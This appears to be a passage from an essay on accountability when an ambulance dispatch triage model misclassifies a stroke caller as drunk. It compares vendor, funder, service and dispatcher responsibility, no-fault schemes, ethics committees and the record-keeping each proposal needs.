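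The vendor could not have predicted this recommendation, but it knew what data the model was trained on. If that data recorded how past dispatchers had classified calls, the model could have learned their habit of mistaking stroke for drunkenness. A vendor with 20 customers can also see a pattern in 20 similar mistakes, even if each customer has seen only one. It therefore had a duty to test for the problem and warn its customers. It did not control how quickly the dispatcher clicked or whether anyone rang back. After the incident, it can retrain the model and alert the other 19 services, which nobody else can do.

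The funder, the public body that pays for the service, had probably never heard of the model. But it knew that stroke patients were waiting 28 minutes instead of 18, and it set the budget. It must answer for the extra 10 minutes, though it may be able to justify them, for example if the money went to a stroke unit that saved more people. It could also have made testing and follow-up a condition of its payments. To put things right, it can increase the budget or set stricter conditions, but neither will help this patient.

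On these facts, most of the blame belongs to the people who approved the model without running an obvious test, and rather little to the dispatcher. If the vendor had found the fault and concealed it, the vendor would deserve the most blame. If the protocol had required stroke questions and the dispatcher had skipped them on a quiet night, she would deserve much more. If the service had tested the model on hundreds of slurred voices and acted on every report, there might be very little blame to assign, but the patient would still be owed the same explanation.

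### Four ways to assign accountability

Making the service responsible by default could help families like hers. The service would explain every serious delay and provide any repair, then settle with vendors and contractors. The patient would not have to find out who wrote the software. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens offer a personal version of this idea, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Someone of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what a machine does. A chief executive could do this in writing before a model goes live.

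Signing a statement probably cannot make someone deserve blame for a mistake she could not have prevented. But she can take on a duty to answer for the mistake and repair the harm, as an insurer takes on a duty to pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's "tracing" condition can help decide who should sign. It requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand the system's abilities and limits, and know that she may have to answer for what it does. An executive who signs without understanding the model would not meet this condition.

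Vendors could also share liability by contract. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues more broadly that clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their companies should all take on responsibility. The size of a vendor's share affects whether it has a financial reason to fix a fault. Suppose a fix costs a vendor £150,000 and would prevent £400,000 in damages. If the vendor pays a quarter of the damages, the fix saves it only £100,000, which is less than the fix costs. If it pays half, the fix saves it £200,000. But small companies may be unable to bear a large share, and any vendor can raise its prices or use the contract to blame staff for not checking.

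No-fault compensation would pay injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries caused by treatment, including a failure to provide treatment in time, and in return patients there generally can't sue for damages. Its law excludes injuries due solely to a decision about allocating resources. A patient who waited only because there were too few ambulances could therefore get nothing, while one who waited because their call was misclassified might qualify. Even without a dispute over fault, someone still has to separate the causes of the delay.

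A no-fault scheme would also find it as hard as a court does to establish that the delay caused the injury. Suppose 40 in 100 stroke patients recover their independence with a prompt response and 38 with a longer wait. The delay accounts for only 2 of the 62 poor outcomes. The scheme could pay each of the 62 about a thirtieth of the full sum, but most would find this a small consolation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mainly object that no-fault schemes can distract from prevention, because people may stop asking why the mistake happened once compensation has been paid.

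Israel has no binding standard for dividing responsibility among clinicians, institutions and vendors. Waitzman and Abramowitz fear that this uncertainty will make some clinicians follow AI to avoid blame and others avoid AI altogether. They recommend that the law specify how responsibility is shared when AI affects an outcome and protect clinicians who weigh its advice in good faith. Under their proposal, institutions would remain responsible for validating and auditing their systems, and vendors' contracts would make them liable for part of the harm from errors.

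They also propose ethics committees for AI in ambulance services and hospitals that include patients' representatives. Existing hospital committees review research and do not monitor software in daily use. The new committees would examine systems before they are introduced, audit them regularly and review vendor agreements. This would help with what Waitzman and Abramowitz call "ethical drift", in which successive updates change who gets priority without anyone approving the result. In the stroke case, a committee might have asked for the missing test. But a committee that meets every three months cannot answer the patient's complaint, and managers may cite its approval as an excuse. The committee also needs the power to see the evidence and stop a system.

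Holding the institution responsible by default seems the best starting point, because it gives a patient one place to go and puts the duty on the organisation most able to repair the harm. The vendor can then be held responsible for its share. Dispatchers who act in good faith can also be protected, provided that the protection limits blame and they still have to explain what they did.

### The records each proposal needs

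None of these arrangements works if nobody can reconstruct the call.

| Proposal | Essential records |
|---|---|
| Institutional responsibility by default | The software's advice, when it appeared, what the dispatcher did and when; the full wait, including for callers sent to a nurse line |
| Shared liability with vendors | The version and settings of the model in use; test results; reports of similar errors from other customers |
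| No-fault compensation | The actual wait; an estimate of the wait with the correct priority; the patient's condition before and after |
| Ethics committees with clear liability rules | Error rates for different groups; every software update; samples of accepted and overridden advice; published incident reviews |

The log should record advice that the dispatcher accepted as well as advice she overrode. In the stroke case she overrode nothing, so a log of overrides alone would be empty. The log should also show what was on her screen, because a label reading "probable drunkenness" could influence her more than a bare priority level.

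A service has to track each wait from the patient's first call until help arrives, even if a contractor sends the ambulance. Otherwise it can improve its figures by transferring the patients who wait longest. Private companies may resist sharing their part of the record. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, where contractors were unable or unwilling to explain mistakes in the software that allocated benefits. The original contract should therefore guarantee the service access to the vendor's records, because the service can still choose another vendor before signing.

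Incident reviews should include mistakes that did no provable harm. With the invented recovery figures, the model could misclassify 100 stroke patients and leave only 2 of them worse off. A service that investigated only proven injuries might never notice the other 98 mistakes, although they have the same cause and remedy. Publishing the reviews without patients' names would also let other services check for the same fault.

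### Cost and defensive practice

Keeping these records costs money that could pay for crews. If a service diverts 10,000 callers a year and spends six minutes tracing what happened to each, it needs 1,000 hours of staff time, or more than half a full-time job. Tracing one in ten would take only 100 hours, but if one diverted caller in 500 comes to serious harm, the sample would include only about 2 of the year's 20 cases. A service could reasonably combine a small random sample with a check of every caller who rings again or goes to hospital within a day, since those callers should include most of the serious cases.

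The more serious objection is that accountability makes people defensive. Oslo's dispatchers already follow their protocol strictly because they expect complaints. After a stroke like the one at the bus stop, every dispatcher in the service might send a fast ambulance to anyone with slurred speech. Suppose the model marks 1,000 such callers as drunk each year, and 20 of them are having strokes. Sending fast ambulances to all 1,000 would reach those 20, but crews would also make 980 urgent journeys to people who are not having strokes, while other patients wait.

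The alternative is to spend a minute asking each of the 1,000 callers about stroke symptoms, which takes about 17 hours a year. If the questions identify 16 of the 20 strokes and raise a false alarm for 100 other callers, the service sends 116 fast ambulances instead of 1,000. It misses 4 strokes but keeps nearly 900 fast responses for other patients. A dispatcher who fears blame has little reason to prefer this, because a missed stroke could end her career, while nobody will blame her for sending fast ambulances to the 980 callers who weren't having a stroke. A medical director who has to answer for the whole queue must consider both the missed strokes and the unnecessary journeys.

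Defensive practice is therefore mainly an argument against blaming individuals for single outcomes. It is a weaker argument against requiring the service to explain its delays, though managers can be defensive too. They may keep a report vague or avoid collecting figures that could embarrass them. Having an outside body write the most serious reviews would reduce the temptation to be vague, and making the records compulsory would reduce the temptation to avoid collecting figures. Staff will also speak more freely if what they tell a review cannot be used to discipline them, except when they have been reckless or have falsified a record. The family should receive the review's findings, including what the dispatcher did, even when the dispatcher is protected from discipline.
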